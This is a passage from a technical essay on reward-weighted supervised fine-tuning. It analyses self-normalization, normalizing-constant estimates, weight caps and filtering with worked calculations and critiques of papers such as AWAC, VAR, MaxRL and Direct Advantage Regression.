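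We can calculate the bias exactly for pass/fail rewards. Suppose the sampling policy succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.5. The table gives our own calculation of the average share of the weight on correct responses.

| Group size | Share on correct responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 16 | 39% |
| 64 | 44% |
| Exact target | 45% |

With one response per group, every weight is 1 and training is plain SFT. As the group size n grows, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

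A fixed total also gives a prompt full influence even if all its responses are bad. Suppose the best of eight answers to a difficult question scores 0.08 and the worst 0.02. After self-normalization, these eight answers together count as much as eight good answers to another question. If the algorithm also standardizes scores within the group, the weights no longer reflect how bad the answers were. A developer can discard such groups or multiply each group's weights by a measure of its overall quality, but multiplying again gives easy prompts more influence.

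### When different prompts share a denominator

Self-normalization over a batch fixes the batch's total weight, so a response's weight depends on the rewards of responses to other prompts. Suppose a batch has four prompts with one response each, and β = 0.2. The same response to the same prompt, with reward 0.5, gets 48% of the weight if the other three responses score 0.3, and 7% if they score 0.8 (own calculation).

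In a large, well-mixed batch, the sum of the weights hardly varies, so dividing by it mostly just rescales them. In a small batch, the division lowers the weights of good responses that appear together and raises the weights of poor responses that appear without better ones. If each prompt has only one response, batch weighting cannot separate the effect of an easy prompt on the reward from that of a good answer. Separating them requires a baseline or an estimate of the prompt's own normalizing constant.

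### What the optimizer cancels

With plain gradient descent, doubling every reward weight has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every weight is ten times larger throughout training, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so the steps stay the same except for the small effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Dividing all the weights in a dataset by their overall mean therefore has almost no effect under Adam.

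Adam does not cancel changes in total weight from batch to batch. With its usual settings, it averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps and the squared gradient over roughly the last 1,000. If one batch has a gradient ten times larger than usual, the denominator rises by only about 5%, so that batch contributes about 9.5 times as much to the next step as an ordinary one (own calculation). Self-normalization removes this variation in total weight, including any part that reflected real differences in quality. Adam also leaves the relative weight of prompts within a batch unchanged.

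Even scaling all the reward weights by a constant matters when training includes either of two common additions. Larger weights make a second term in the loss, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model, relatively weaker. They also cause gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length, to affect more steps.

### Estimating the normalizer for a robot's state

Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, compared results with and without an estimate of the normalizing constant. The exact target for this weighted robot-control method requires dividing each weight by a constant Z(s) for the robot's current state s, which they estimated for every example from ten sampled actions.

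The tasks used a simulated five-fingered hand. The starting data for each task was 25 human demonstrations and 500 recordings of a controller trained to imitate them. The table gives success rates after further practice.

| Task | With estimated Z(s) | Without Z(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen to a given position | 84% | 98% |
| Open a door | 0% | 95% |
| Pick up a ball and move it | 0% | 54% |

Nair and colleagues suggest that errors in estimating the normalizing constant outweighed the benefit of correcting for it. The constant changes only how much each state counts, and the recorded states already differ from those the trained controller will meet, so preserving their exact proportions may have little value.

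Ten samples give a poor estimate of the denominator. For normally distributed advantages, the typical relative error is 41% when the spread of advantages equals the temperature, and 230% when it is twice the temperature (own calculation). The recorded action isn't one of the ten samples, so if all ten have low advantages, its weight can become extremely large. Group self-normalization avoids this by including each response in its own denominator, which keeps its weight from exceeding one.

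The test also estimates Z(s) from the wrong actions. In the derivation, Z(s) is an average over the actions of whatever produced the data, but the implementation samples actions from the controller being trained. The difference between the two averages grows as the controller improves. The results are good evidence against this estimate, but they don't show that an accurate constant would hurt performance.

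### Variational Alignment with Re-weighting

Du and colleagues estimate the constant for language models without generating any extra responses. Their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), starts from a batch of B prompts with one response each. For prompt xᵢ, it treats the responses to all the prompts in the batch as possible answers:

Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) · Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β) · π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ)

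Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, and r(xᵢ,yⱼ) is the reward for answering prompt xᵢ with response yⱼ. The prompt's own response yᵢ has weight exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β)/Ẑ(xᵢ). A batch of eight requires 64 reward scores, which the developer can compute before training. In one comparison, an epoch took 37 minutes with this method and 28 with plain SFT.

The formula has a serious problem if it uses the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose each response has 100 tokens, and the reference model typically gives each token a probability of 0.5 after the right prompt and 0.2 after a wrong one. The response to the right prompt then has probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, and an unrelated response has 0.2¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁷⁰. An unrelated response would need a reward about 92β higher to contribute as much to the sum (own calculation).

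The prompt's own term therefore dominates, and Ẑ(xᵢ) is approximately exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β) · π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)/B. Dividing by it gives

weight ≈ B / π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The reward has cancelled out, leaving a weight of about 10³¹ in this example. This weight doubles with each extra token, so a 110-token response would get about 1,000 times the weight of a 100-token one. Adam can't correct for this because the weights differ within the batch. Training would consist almost entirely of imitating the longest or least likely response in each batch.

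In an earlier version, *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ) also multiplies the numerator of the weight. When the prompt's own term dominates, the weight is approximately 1 for every example, and the method becomes plain SFT. The benchmark scores are identical in both versions for the three batch sizes they share, so at most one of the two formulas can describe those runs.

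The experiments may have used a modified probability, such as the average per token. With that average, the earlier formula would give a weight of 0.26 in the example above if all the rewards were equal, and 0.88 if the unrelated responses scored 3β lower (own calculation). The reward would matter, but mainly as a measure of how much better a response is than answers to other questions. The published version does not mention modifying the probability and gives no value for β. Du and colleagues have released their code, which should show what the experiments computed.

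They tested the effect of batch size by training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 prompts. The benchmarks were GSM8K and tests of general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and difficult reasoning (BBH). The estimate in the last column uses eight responses per prompt, sampled from the reference model.

| Benchmark | Batch of 2 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Eight dedicated samples |
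|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.59 | 69.09 | 69.11 | 67.83 |
| GSM8K | 72.55 | 75.44 | 74.30 | 75.97 |
| HumanEval | 65.24 | 68.29 | 68.90 | 65.85 |
| BBH | 62.57 | 60.32 | 61.35 | 63.66 |
| Average | 67.49 | 68.28 | 68.42 | 68.32 |

Du and colleagues conclude that larger batches help slightly and that the method also works with a batch of two. The average score rose from 67.49 with a batch of two to 68.42 with a batch of eight, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that larger batches help. Nearly all of it comes from HumanEval, where the model solved six more of the 164 problems with the larger batch, adding 0.91 points to the average (own calculation).

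The training data also make this a weak test of the weights. Each prompt came with four responses from different models, and Du and colleagues kept only the one with the highest average score. In every setting, the model therefore learns to imitate these top-scoring responses. We'd expect similar scores across settings if the weights hardly mattered on such data.

They also measured the variance of the estimate Ẑ. It fell sharply as the batch grew from two to eight, and at small batch sizes it was lower than with dedicated samples. But an estimate with low variance can still be inaccurate. If the prompt's own term dominates, Ẑ is that term divided by the batch size B, so its variance across examples falls 16-fold between batches of two and eight without the estimate getting any closer to the true constant (own calculation).

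The wider results are strong but don't isolate the effect of the weighting. Du and colleagues compared VAR with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, VAR had the higher average reward in 19 of 20 comparisons across ten models (own count). The same reward model supplied the weights and scored the test. On Qwen2.5-3B, VAR scored 67.25 and GRPO 68.23, but an epoch took 42 minutes with VAR and nearly three hours with GRPO.

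None of these comparisons includes a model trained only by plain SFT on the same preferred responses. The cancellation makes that comparison essential, because plain SFT might explain most of VAR's success.

### Making the constant known in advance

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) avoid the estimate by changing the reward. They replace it with a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If there are no ties, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the constant is always

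Z = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.2 this is 29.5. They fit the model to the target by regression, not weighted SFT, but the same transformation would work for reward weights. Every prompt would have the same average weight, and at β = 0.2 the ESS would be 39% of the number of responses (own calculation).

Quantiles also remove the effect of extreme scores, since the best response can never have a quantile above 1. Like group standardization, they can exaggerate small differences, so a score difference of 0.001 can move a response from the middle of the ranking to the top. Estimating the quantiles also requires sampling enough reference responses.

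### Softmax weights in distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the responses of a larger "teacher". *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* standardizes the rewards within each group of eight teacher responses, then converts them to weights with a softmax, the formula a language model uses to turn scores into token probabilities.

The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student 1.5 billion. The baseline student trained only on the teacher's highest-reward response to each prompt. The table gives accuracy on five benchmarks. GSM-PLUS contains altered GSM8K problems, and OPEN-S1 and OPEN-RS contain harder maths problems.

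| Benchmark | Student before training | Best response only | Softmax weights | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.5% | 72.9% | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| GSM-PLUS | 30.1% | 51.1% | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| OPEN-S1 | 13.5% | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| OPEN-RS | 15.2% | 13.8% | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 15.9% | 30.1% | 23.6% | 37.5% |

The weighted student did much better on maths and worse on general knowledge. The weights may explain only part of the difference. The weighted student saw eight responses per prompt instead of one and needed about 4.5 times as much computing time. Its loss also included a penalty that lowers the probability of tokens in incorrect answers.

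That penalty probably supplied most of the training signal from wrong answers. With pass/fail rewards and a temperature of 0.5, correct responses would receive at least 97% of the weight in any group of eight that contained one (own calculation). The weighted part of the loss was therefore close to filtered imitation, with a preference for short answers. Training on the same eight responses with no penalty and equal weights on the correct ones would show whether the softmax adds anything.

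### Dividing by the number of successes

When the reward is 0 or 1, self-normalization at a temperature near zero gives each of K correct responses a weight of 1/K. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same weights in a different way. Ordinary reinforcement learning sums the gradients of the successful responses and divides by the number of samples, N, which maximizes the success rate. The paper's method, MaxRL, divides by K instead, and gives a prompt no gradient if every response fails.

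With unlimited samples, this maximizes log p. With N samples, the average update follows the gradient of a different objective, which the paper derives from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

average update = Σ (1/k) · ∇pass@k, for k from 1 to N

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, each term equals (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · ∇p, and the sum is

∇p · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p

The factor after ∇p is the chance of at least one success in the group, divided by the success rate. It shows how much training scales a prompt's gradient compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table compares it with the factor that results from dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does (own calculation).

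| Success rate | Divide by successes, N = 8 | Divide by successes, N = 64 | Unlimited samples | Divide by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 | 47 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

Both methods emphasize hard prompts, but dividing by the standard deviation also emphasizes prompts that the model almost always solves. A larger group reduces noise in either method, and in MaxRL it also changes the objective by bringing the factor closer to 1/p.

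The practical version of MaxRL subtracts a baseline and uses the advantage (r − r̄)/r̄, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the values for pass/fail rewards, where a success gets (1 − p)/p and a failure gets −1, with p the group's success rate. With one success in eight responses, the success gets 7 and each failure gets −1. As the temperature falls to zero, the centred weights of Hernandez and colleagues approach these same values (own calculation). Some of the weights are negative, so the method depends on fresh responses from the model being trained.

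On maths problems, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports efficiency gains of up to 20 times over GRPO when the trained model makes many attempts and a perfect checker picks out the correct ones. This fits the theory, because extra weight on rare successes should help most when one success among many attempts is enough.

The extra weight also amplifies the checker's mistakes. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same normalization, notes that a single success among eight attempts counts eight times as much as it would under the ordinary average. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, about half of the apparent successes are wrong (own calculation). When a wrong answer is the only one to pass, dividing by the number of successes gives it the prompt's entire positive weight.

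## What does capping the weights change?

A weight cap limits how much one example can influence training. The algorithm computes w = exp((r − b)/β), then uses min(w, ω_max) in the loss. Peng and colleagues added a cap because a few actions occasionally got weights large enough to make the gradient explode. The cap prevents this, but it also changes the distribution the model is trained to match.

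### A cap on the weight is a ceiling on the reward

A weight reaches the cap when its reward is β·ln ω_max above the baseline. Every higher reward gets the same weight, so

min(w, ω_max) = exp((min(r, b + β·ln ω_max) − b)/β)

Capping the weights is the same as capping the rewards at b + β·ln ω_max and then weighting as usual. Responses with rewards above this ceiling all get the same weight.

The eight responses from the earlier sections have a mean reward of 0.5, which is the baseline here. At β = 0.05, a cap of 20 puts the reward ceiling at 0.65, and all responses above it get the same weight. The cap lowers the weights of the top two responses from 54.6 and 403 to 20. The table shows the effect of several caps (own calculation).

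| Cap | Reward ceiling | Best response's share | ESS | Average reward of the target | KL divergence from μ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% | 1.3 | 0.784 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 61% | 2.1 | 0.754 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 40% | 2.9 | 0.716 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 29% | 3.8 | 0.674 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 19% | 5.3 | 0.613 | 0.37 |

A cap of 20 more than doubles the effective sample size (ESS) and lowers the target's average reward by about 0.07. With a cap of 1, the five responses at or above the baseline share nearly all the weight equally, which is close to filtered imitation.

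Raising the temperature β also spreads the weight more evenly. Without a cap, β = 0.119 gives the same average reward as β = 0.05 with a cap of 20. The uncapped target diverges less from the sampling policy, by 0.77 nats instead of 0.89, but has a slightly lower ESS, 2.7 instead of 2.9 (own calculation).

The cap also makes the weights less sensitive to small scoring errors near the top. Without a cap, scoring the runner-up 0.8 instead of 0.7 at β = 0.05 would raise its share from 12% to 49% (see the section on temperature). With a cap of 20, its share is 40% at either score.

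### The ceiling moves with the baseline

The cap applies once a reward exceeds the baseline by β·ln ω_max, which is 0.15 at β = 0.05 with a cap of 20. If the developer's estimate of the baseline is wrong by that much, the cap has a quite different effect. With a baseline of 0.35 instead of 0.5, the cap applies to rewards above 0.5, and the top five responses get equal weight. With a baseline of 0.65, it applies only above 0.8, so it has almost no effect and the best response again gets 86% of the weight.

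Without a baseline, the ceiling is at 0.15, below all eight rewards. Every response then has a weight of 20, and training is plain imitation. The ESS is 8, the maximum, so a developer who monitored only the ESS would see nothing wrong.

The effect of a cap also depends on the scale of the weights. If an algorithm first rescales the weights to average 1 over a group of eight, no weight can exceed 8, so a cap of 20 does nothing. Capping first and normalizing afterwards keeps the shares in the table above.

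With pass/fail rewards, all successful responses have the same reward, so a cap doesn't hide any differences between them. It only limits the ratio between the weights of successes and failures. Without a baseline, failures have a weight of 1 and successes at most 20, so the cap acts as a minimum temperature of 1/ln 20, or about 0.33 (own calculation).

### Less noise, more bias

For normally distributed rewards, we can calculate how much of the gain a cap gives up. Let t be a response's reward in standard deviations above the mean, and use the mean reward as the baseline. For a normally distributed t, the average of t·f(t) equals the average slope of f. The slope of the capped weight is (σ/β)·w below the cap and zero above it. Dividing by the average weight gives

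gain in mean reward = (σ²/β) · (share of the total weight held by responses below the cap)

Without a cap, this share is 1 and the formula reduces to the one in the section on temperature. The next table gives the formula's results at β = σ/2 (own calculation). The last column gives the ESS of uncapped weights at the higher temperature that produces the same gain.

| Cap | Gain in average reward | ESS as a share of n | ESS without a cap, same gain |
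|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00σ | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1.62σ | 13% | 7% |
| 20 | 1.26σ | 29% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.90σ | 50% | 45% |

With 100 responses, a cap of 20 raises the ESS from about 2 to 29, which is probably worth the smaller gain. With 100,000 responses, the uncapped ESS is above 1,800, so noise is a much smaller problem, but the cap still lowers the gain from 2σ to 1.26σ.

Statisticians deal with this by letting the cap grow with the sample. In *Truncated Importance Sampling* (2008), Edward Ionides proposed capping importance weights at a level proportional to √n, where n is the sample size. A short calculation shows why this rate works. Suppose the weights average 1, and we use them to average some quantity that lies between −1 and 1. For a cap τ,

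variance ≤ τ/n

bias ≤ (average of w²)/(4τ)

The first bound holds because the square of a capped weight is at most τ·w, and the second because w − τ is at most w²/(4τ). If τ = √n, the variance is at most 1/√n, so it approaches zero as n grows, even if the average of w² is infinite. If that average is finite, the squared bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, the usual rate for the variance.

A cap of 20 is much stricter than this rule at low temperatures. At β = σ/2, uncapped weights average 7.4, so the cap is 2.7 times the average. The rule's multiple, √n, is that small only when n is about 7 (own calculation). A fixed cap is therefore better understood as a change to the reward than as a way to estimate the original target.

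### Other ways to limit the weights

Some algorithms, including that of Shih and colleagues, limit the exponent, (r − b)/β, before exponentiating. Limiting it to ln ω_max gives the same weights as capping them at ω_max, and also avoids numbers too large for the computer to store. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential overflows at an exponent of about 89, which an advantage (r − b) of 4.4 is enough to reach at β = 0.05 (own calculation). *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020), which trains robot controllers to adapt to new tasks from recorded data, clips the exponents to prevent overflow and exploding gradients.

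*AWLS* rescales the advantages to run from 0 to 1, which limits the weights while always giving a better action a higher weight. At its chosen inverse temperature of 3, the largest possible weight is about 20 times the smallest. The limit loosens quickly as the inverse temperature rises, and at 10, the highest setting tested, the ratio can reach 22,000 (own calculation). The success rate at 10 was about as high as at 3, so a wide range of possible weights doesn't necessarily do harm.

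Other methods set a lower limit as well as an upper one. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted version of SFT uses weights based on ratios between two models' probabilities, and clips them to between 0.2 and 1.8. If every example's weight stays in this range, the ESS can't fall below 36% of the number of examples (own calculation). But the lower limit also means that the worst example keeps at least a ninth of the best one's weight.

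Gradient clipping, mentioned in the previous section, can stop one batch from moving the model too far, because it shortens the gradient of the whole batch without changing its direction. It doesn't change the relative weights of the examples within the batch. If a batch consists of our eight responses at β = 0.05, the best response still has 86% of the weight after gradient clipping. A weight cap of 20 reduces that share to 40%, which changes the direction of the step.

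### The same cap at two temperatures

Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 and a cap of 20 in all their experiments. With these settings, the cap takes effect when an action's return is 0.15 above the baseline. Final returns on the tasks in the first table of the robot control section ranged from 229 to more than 9,000. If the advantages were on the same scale as the returns, the cap would have applied to almost every better-than-expected action.

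The paper doesn't mention standardizing the advantages, but *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* describes standardization as part of Peng and colleagues' method. An implementation in d3rlpy, an open-source reinforcement learning library, also standardizes the advantages over each batch, and it defaults to the paper's temperature (β = 0.05) and cap (20). A later version of d3rlpy keeps the standardization and the cap but changes the default temperature to 1. Peng and colleagues' released code should show what scale their temperature refers to.

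For normally distributed advantages, the cap applies to 44% of examples at the earlier default, β = 0.05, but to only about 0.1% at the later default, β = 1. The later default raises the average advantage more (by 0.98 standard deviations instead of 0.86) and with less divergence (0.48 nats instead of 0.73), but its ESS is somewhat lower, at 40% of the examples instead of 47% (own calculation).

### Direct Advantage Regression

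He and colleagues use the same temperature and cap to train language models, and theirs is one of the few studies to test the cap itself. Their algorithm, Direct Advantage Regression (outlined in the first section), starts from an objective with two KL penalties, one for moving away from a fixed reference model, π_ref, and one for moving away from the current model, which wrote the responses and is therefore the sampling policy μ.

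Let β be the sum of the two penalty strengths, and let κ be the reference model's share of that sum. (He and colleagues use α and β for the separate strengths.) The best policy is then

target(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^κ · μ(y|x)^(1−κ) · exp(A(x,y)/β)

where A is the advantage. The responses come from μ, so dividing the target by μ(y|x) gives the weight:

w = (π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x))^κ · exp(A(x,y)/β)

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference model. If the current model is 1,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the factor is 0.5 with κ = 0.1 and 0.06 with κ = 0.4 (own calculation).

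The algorithm uses batch-standardized advantages in this formula and caps the product of the two factors at 20. After each round of training, the updated model generates the responses for the next round.

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. The rewards were scores from 1 to 10 given by the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. β was 0.05, κ was 0.1, and Qwen2-7B wrote four responses per prompt. Each round covered 512 examples and made four gradient updates. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from the trained and reference models on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over three runs. RLOO is a policy gradient method that uses the mean reward of the other responses to a prompt as its baseline, and PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

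| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Advantage Regression | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| DPO with fresh AI preferences | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |

The PPO results are a weak comparison because He et al. report that PPO was very sensitive to its settings and performed poorly. Imitating the best of four responses did nearly as well as their method on summaries and harmlessness, so the exponential weights may not explain most of that method's lead on those two tasks.

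A second experiment trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with a reward model based on human ratings and raised κ to 0.4. The score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 8.40 to 8.53 in the paper's table, or 8.57 in its text. RLOO scored 8.50, which is too close to tell which method is better.

He and colleagues also varied the main settings on the helpfulness task. They used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge in these tests, although it had also supplied the training rewards.

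- They tried temperatures from 0.01 to 0.1. The best was 0.05, while 0.01 and 0.03 came close and only 0.1 was clearly worse.
- They varied κ from 0.1 to 0.8. Higher values kept the model closer to the reference model, with shorter responses and lower win rates.
- A cap of 20 worked best, and both lower and higher caps reduced performance.
- The number of responses per prompt made little difference. Even one was enough for nearly the best result.

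With one response per prompt, the prompt's mean reward is the response's own reward, so subtracting it would make every advantage zero. He and colleagues describe this case as a reward-weighted algorithm, so they seem to have skipped the subtraction. If so, standardizing over the batch makes the batch's mean reward the baseline for every prompt, which favours easy prompts, as explained in the section on baselines. The result suggests that this imbalance did little harm on this task.

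### With standardized advantages, the cap acts as a filter

The cap may explain why changing the temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 made so little difference. At β = 0.05, every response more than 0.15 standard deviations above the mean reaches a cap of 20. If advantages are normally distributed, these are 44% of responses and hold 96% of the total weight. The rule is therefore close to keeping the above-average responses and discarding the rest.

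The next table shows that the temperature then has little effect. We inferred this from the published settings, assuming normally distributed advantages and leaving out the reference-model factor.

| Temperature | Share of responses at the cap | ESS as a share of n | Gain in average advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 49% | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 46% | 48% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 44% | 47% | 0.86 |
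| 0.1 | 38% | 44% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 29% | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 40% | 0.98 |

As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, the weights become more selective, as they would without a cap. Below 0.5 the effect reverses, because so many responses reach the cap that the weights even out again. The gain then falls towards 0.80, the value for keeping only the above-average half of responses. He and colleagues recommend a higher temperature when the scorer is unreliable, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 would do little to make this rule more cautious.

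The real rewards may have made the rule even closer to a filter. If the scorer used whole numbers from 1 to 10, any response above the mean of its group of four was at least 0.25 points above it. As long as the standard deviation of the advantages was below about 1.7 points, every above-average response would reach the cap of 20, and a response exactly at the mean would have a weight of 1. With a standard deviation of 1 point, a response 0.25 points below the mean would have a weight of 0.007 (own calculation).

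Including the reference-model factor changes this picture only slightly at κ = 0.1. A response then reaches the cap if its standardized advantage exceeds

β · (ln ω_max + κ · log(μ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))

At He and colleagues' main settings, this threshold rises by 0.005 standard deviations for each nat by which the current model's log-probability for a response exceeds the reference model's. A difference of 30 nats on every response raises the threshold only from 0.15 to 0.30, and 38% of responses still reach the cap. At κ = 0.8, the same difference would raise the threshold to 1.35, leaving 9% at the cap. This fits the finding that higher values of κ made training more conservative.

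The reference-model factor has so little effect partly because He and colleagues cap the product of the two factors. Peng and colleagues cap exp(A/β), which is the only factor in their weights. A response one standard deviation above the mean has an advantage factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. A reference-model factor of 0.5 halves this, but the product is still far above the cap of 20, so the final weight doesn't change. Bringing the weight below the cap would take a difference of 170 nats. If the algorithm capped the advantage factor before multiplying, the same halving would lower the weight from 20 to 10 (own calculations). He and colleagues cap the product to keep gradients from vanishing on responses with a very small reference-model factor.

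The filter explanation fits the similar results at κ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, but it doesn't explain why the result at κ = 0.1 is clearly worse, since the calculated weights there are only slightly different. Doubling the temperature also doubles the effect of the reference-model factor on the threshold, but that effect is still small at κ = 0.1.

The calculation also suggests that the size of the cap should have little effect. At β = 0.05, a cap of 5 applies to 47% of responses and a cap of 100 to 41%, so both give the maximum weight to nearly the same responses. The cap mainly sets the overall scale of the weights, and He and colleagues trained with Adafactor, which, like Adam, largely cancels changes in scale. The advantage of a cap of 20 over other caps may therefore come from something the calculation leaves out, such as gradient clipping, or from variation between runs.

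### Does capping hide differences that matter?

Du and colleagues object that clipping makes it impossible to tell similar responses apart. In their example, two responses have rewards of 100 and 99, and a clipped method gives each a probability of about one half, so their method uses exponential weights without a cap.

PPO and A-LoL, an offline method that trains on stored responses, clip the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under an earlier or reference model. This limits how far an update can move the trained model from the other model, whatever the rewards are. A weight cap limits the exponentiated reward instead.

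Whether a cap on reward weights removes the difference between two responses depends on the baseline. Suppose β = 0.05, the cap is 20 and the rewards are 100 and 99. With a baseline of 99.5, the better response has a weight of 20 and the other has 0.00005, so the worse response has almost no effect on training. With a baseline of 98, both weights reach the cap and the difference disappears (own calculation). A cap therefore preserves the distinction between above-average and below-average responses but can lose distinctions among the good ones.

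*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) warns that in robot control, clipping the advantages may make it impossible to tell the best actions apart. It suggests normalizing the advantages instead, either with a running average or by standardizing the output of the network that estimates them. It also reports that changing the temperature alone could turn a near-failure into a state-of-the-art result. He and colleagues saw far less sensitivity to temperature, as we'd expect if the cap had turned their weights into a filter. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the cap.

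In the ablation by He and colleagues, raising the cap made results worse, which is some evidence against the objection that losing distinctions among good responses does serious harm. But at β = 0.05, a higher cap restores few of those distinctions, because even a cap of 100 leaves the top 41% of responses tied. A temperature near 1 would be a better test, since weights there rise gradually with the advantage and a cap of 20 affects almost none of them. The highest temperature they tried was 0.1.

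## When is keeping the good examples as good as weighting them?

A developer can skip the exponential formula and fine-tune on the best responses with equal weights. To compare the methods fairly, we set each one to produce the same gain in average reward, then compare how far their targets move from the sampling policy and how much of the data they effectively use.

### Four ways to gain two standard deviations

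Suppose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer wants a target whose average reward is 2σ higher. The table compares four methods that reach this average (own calculation, for a large sample). The effective share is the effective sample size (ESS) divided by the number of responses. For best-of-n imitation and filtering, it is the share of responses kept.

| Method | Setting | KL divergence from μ (nats) | Effective share | Reward spread of the target |
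|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | β = σ/2 | 2.00 | 1.8% | 1.00σ |
| Best-of-n imitation | n = 27 | 2.33 | 3.7% | 0.50σ |
| Filtered imitation | top 5.8% | 2.85 | 5.8% | 0.38σ |
| Linear weights | zero up to 1.13σ above the mean, then rising linearly | 2.39 | 7.4% | 0.51σ |

The standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n imitation is log n − (n−1)/n. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this formula to measure how strongly the selection optimizes the reward. For a filter that keeps a fraction q of the responses, the divergence is log(1/q).

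Three of the methods are each the best possible by a different measure. Exponential weights have the smallest KL divergence for a given gain, as the first section explained. Linear weights have the smallest variance, and so the highest ESS. To see why, let t be a response's reward in standard deviations above the mean. We want to minimize the average of w² while keeping the average of w at 1 and the average of w·t at 2, with no negative weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

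w = a + b·t where this is positive, and w = 0 elsewhere

Squaring penalizes very large weights heavily, and the exponential formula gives such weights to rare extremes.

Filtering reaches a gain of 2σ with a smaller maximum weight than any other method, 17 times the average. This is because, if no response may have more than M times the average weight, the largest gain comes from giving the top 1/M of responses that maximum weight and the rest zero.

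Best-of-27 imitation wastes data because it discards even a runner-up that would have won most other groups. With several hundred responses to a prompt, a developer could rank them all together and weight each by its chance of winning a random group of 27. This would keep the same target but raise the effective share from 3.7% to 7.3%, almost the maximum (own calculation). With only 27 responses to a prompt, imitating the best one is the only way to gain 2σ on average, because every other weighting gives some weight to responses with lower rewards.

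### Small steps on fresh samples

The ranking by data use changes if the developer can sample new responses after each round of training. Exponential weights multiply over rounds, so four rounds at β = 2σ have the same target as a single round at β = σ/2 (see the section on temperature). Each of the four rounds has an effective share of 78%, compared with 1.8% for the single round.

The other two common methods also combine over rounds. If three responses are each the best of three, the best of them is the best of nine, so three rounds of best-of-3 imitation amount to best-of-27. Keeping the top 49% four times, with a new threshold each time, amounts to keeping the top 5.8% once. The next table shows how many responses each method needs for an ESS of 1,000 in every round (own calculation).

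| Method | Responses, one round | Several smaller rounds | Effective share per round | Responses, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 54,600 | four at β = 2σ | 78% | 5,100 |
| Best-of-n imitation | 27,000 | three of best-of-3 | 33% | 9,000 |
| Filtered imitation | 17,200 | four keeping the top 49% | 49% | 8,200 |

Exponential weighting goes from needing the most data to needing the least when the steps are small. For a gain of 0.5σ, even the best possible weights have an effective share of only 80%, and exponential weights lose almost nothing by comparison (own calculation).

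The calculation assumes that the model fits each target exactly and that the reward spread stays the same. Exponential weights preserve the spread of a normal distribution, but real rewards usually have a maximum, so the spread shrinks as the model approaches that maximum. If the spread fell by 20% after each round and the developer left β unchanged, four rounds would gain 1.16σ instead of 2σ (own calculation).

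Small steps reduce the noise of training, but they don't protect against a flawed scorer. Four mild rounds have the same final target as one severe round, so they exploit the scorer's errors just as much.

### Thresholds and exponential weights in robot control

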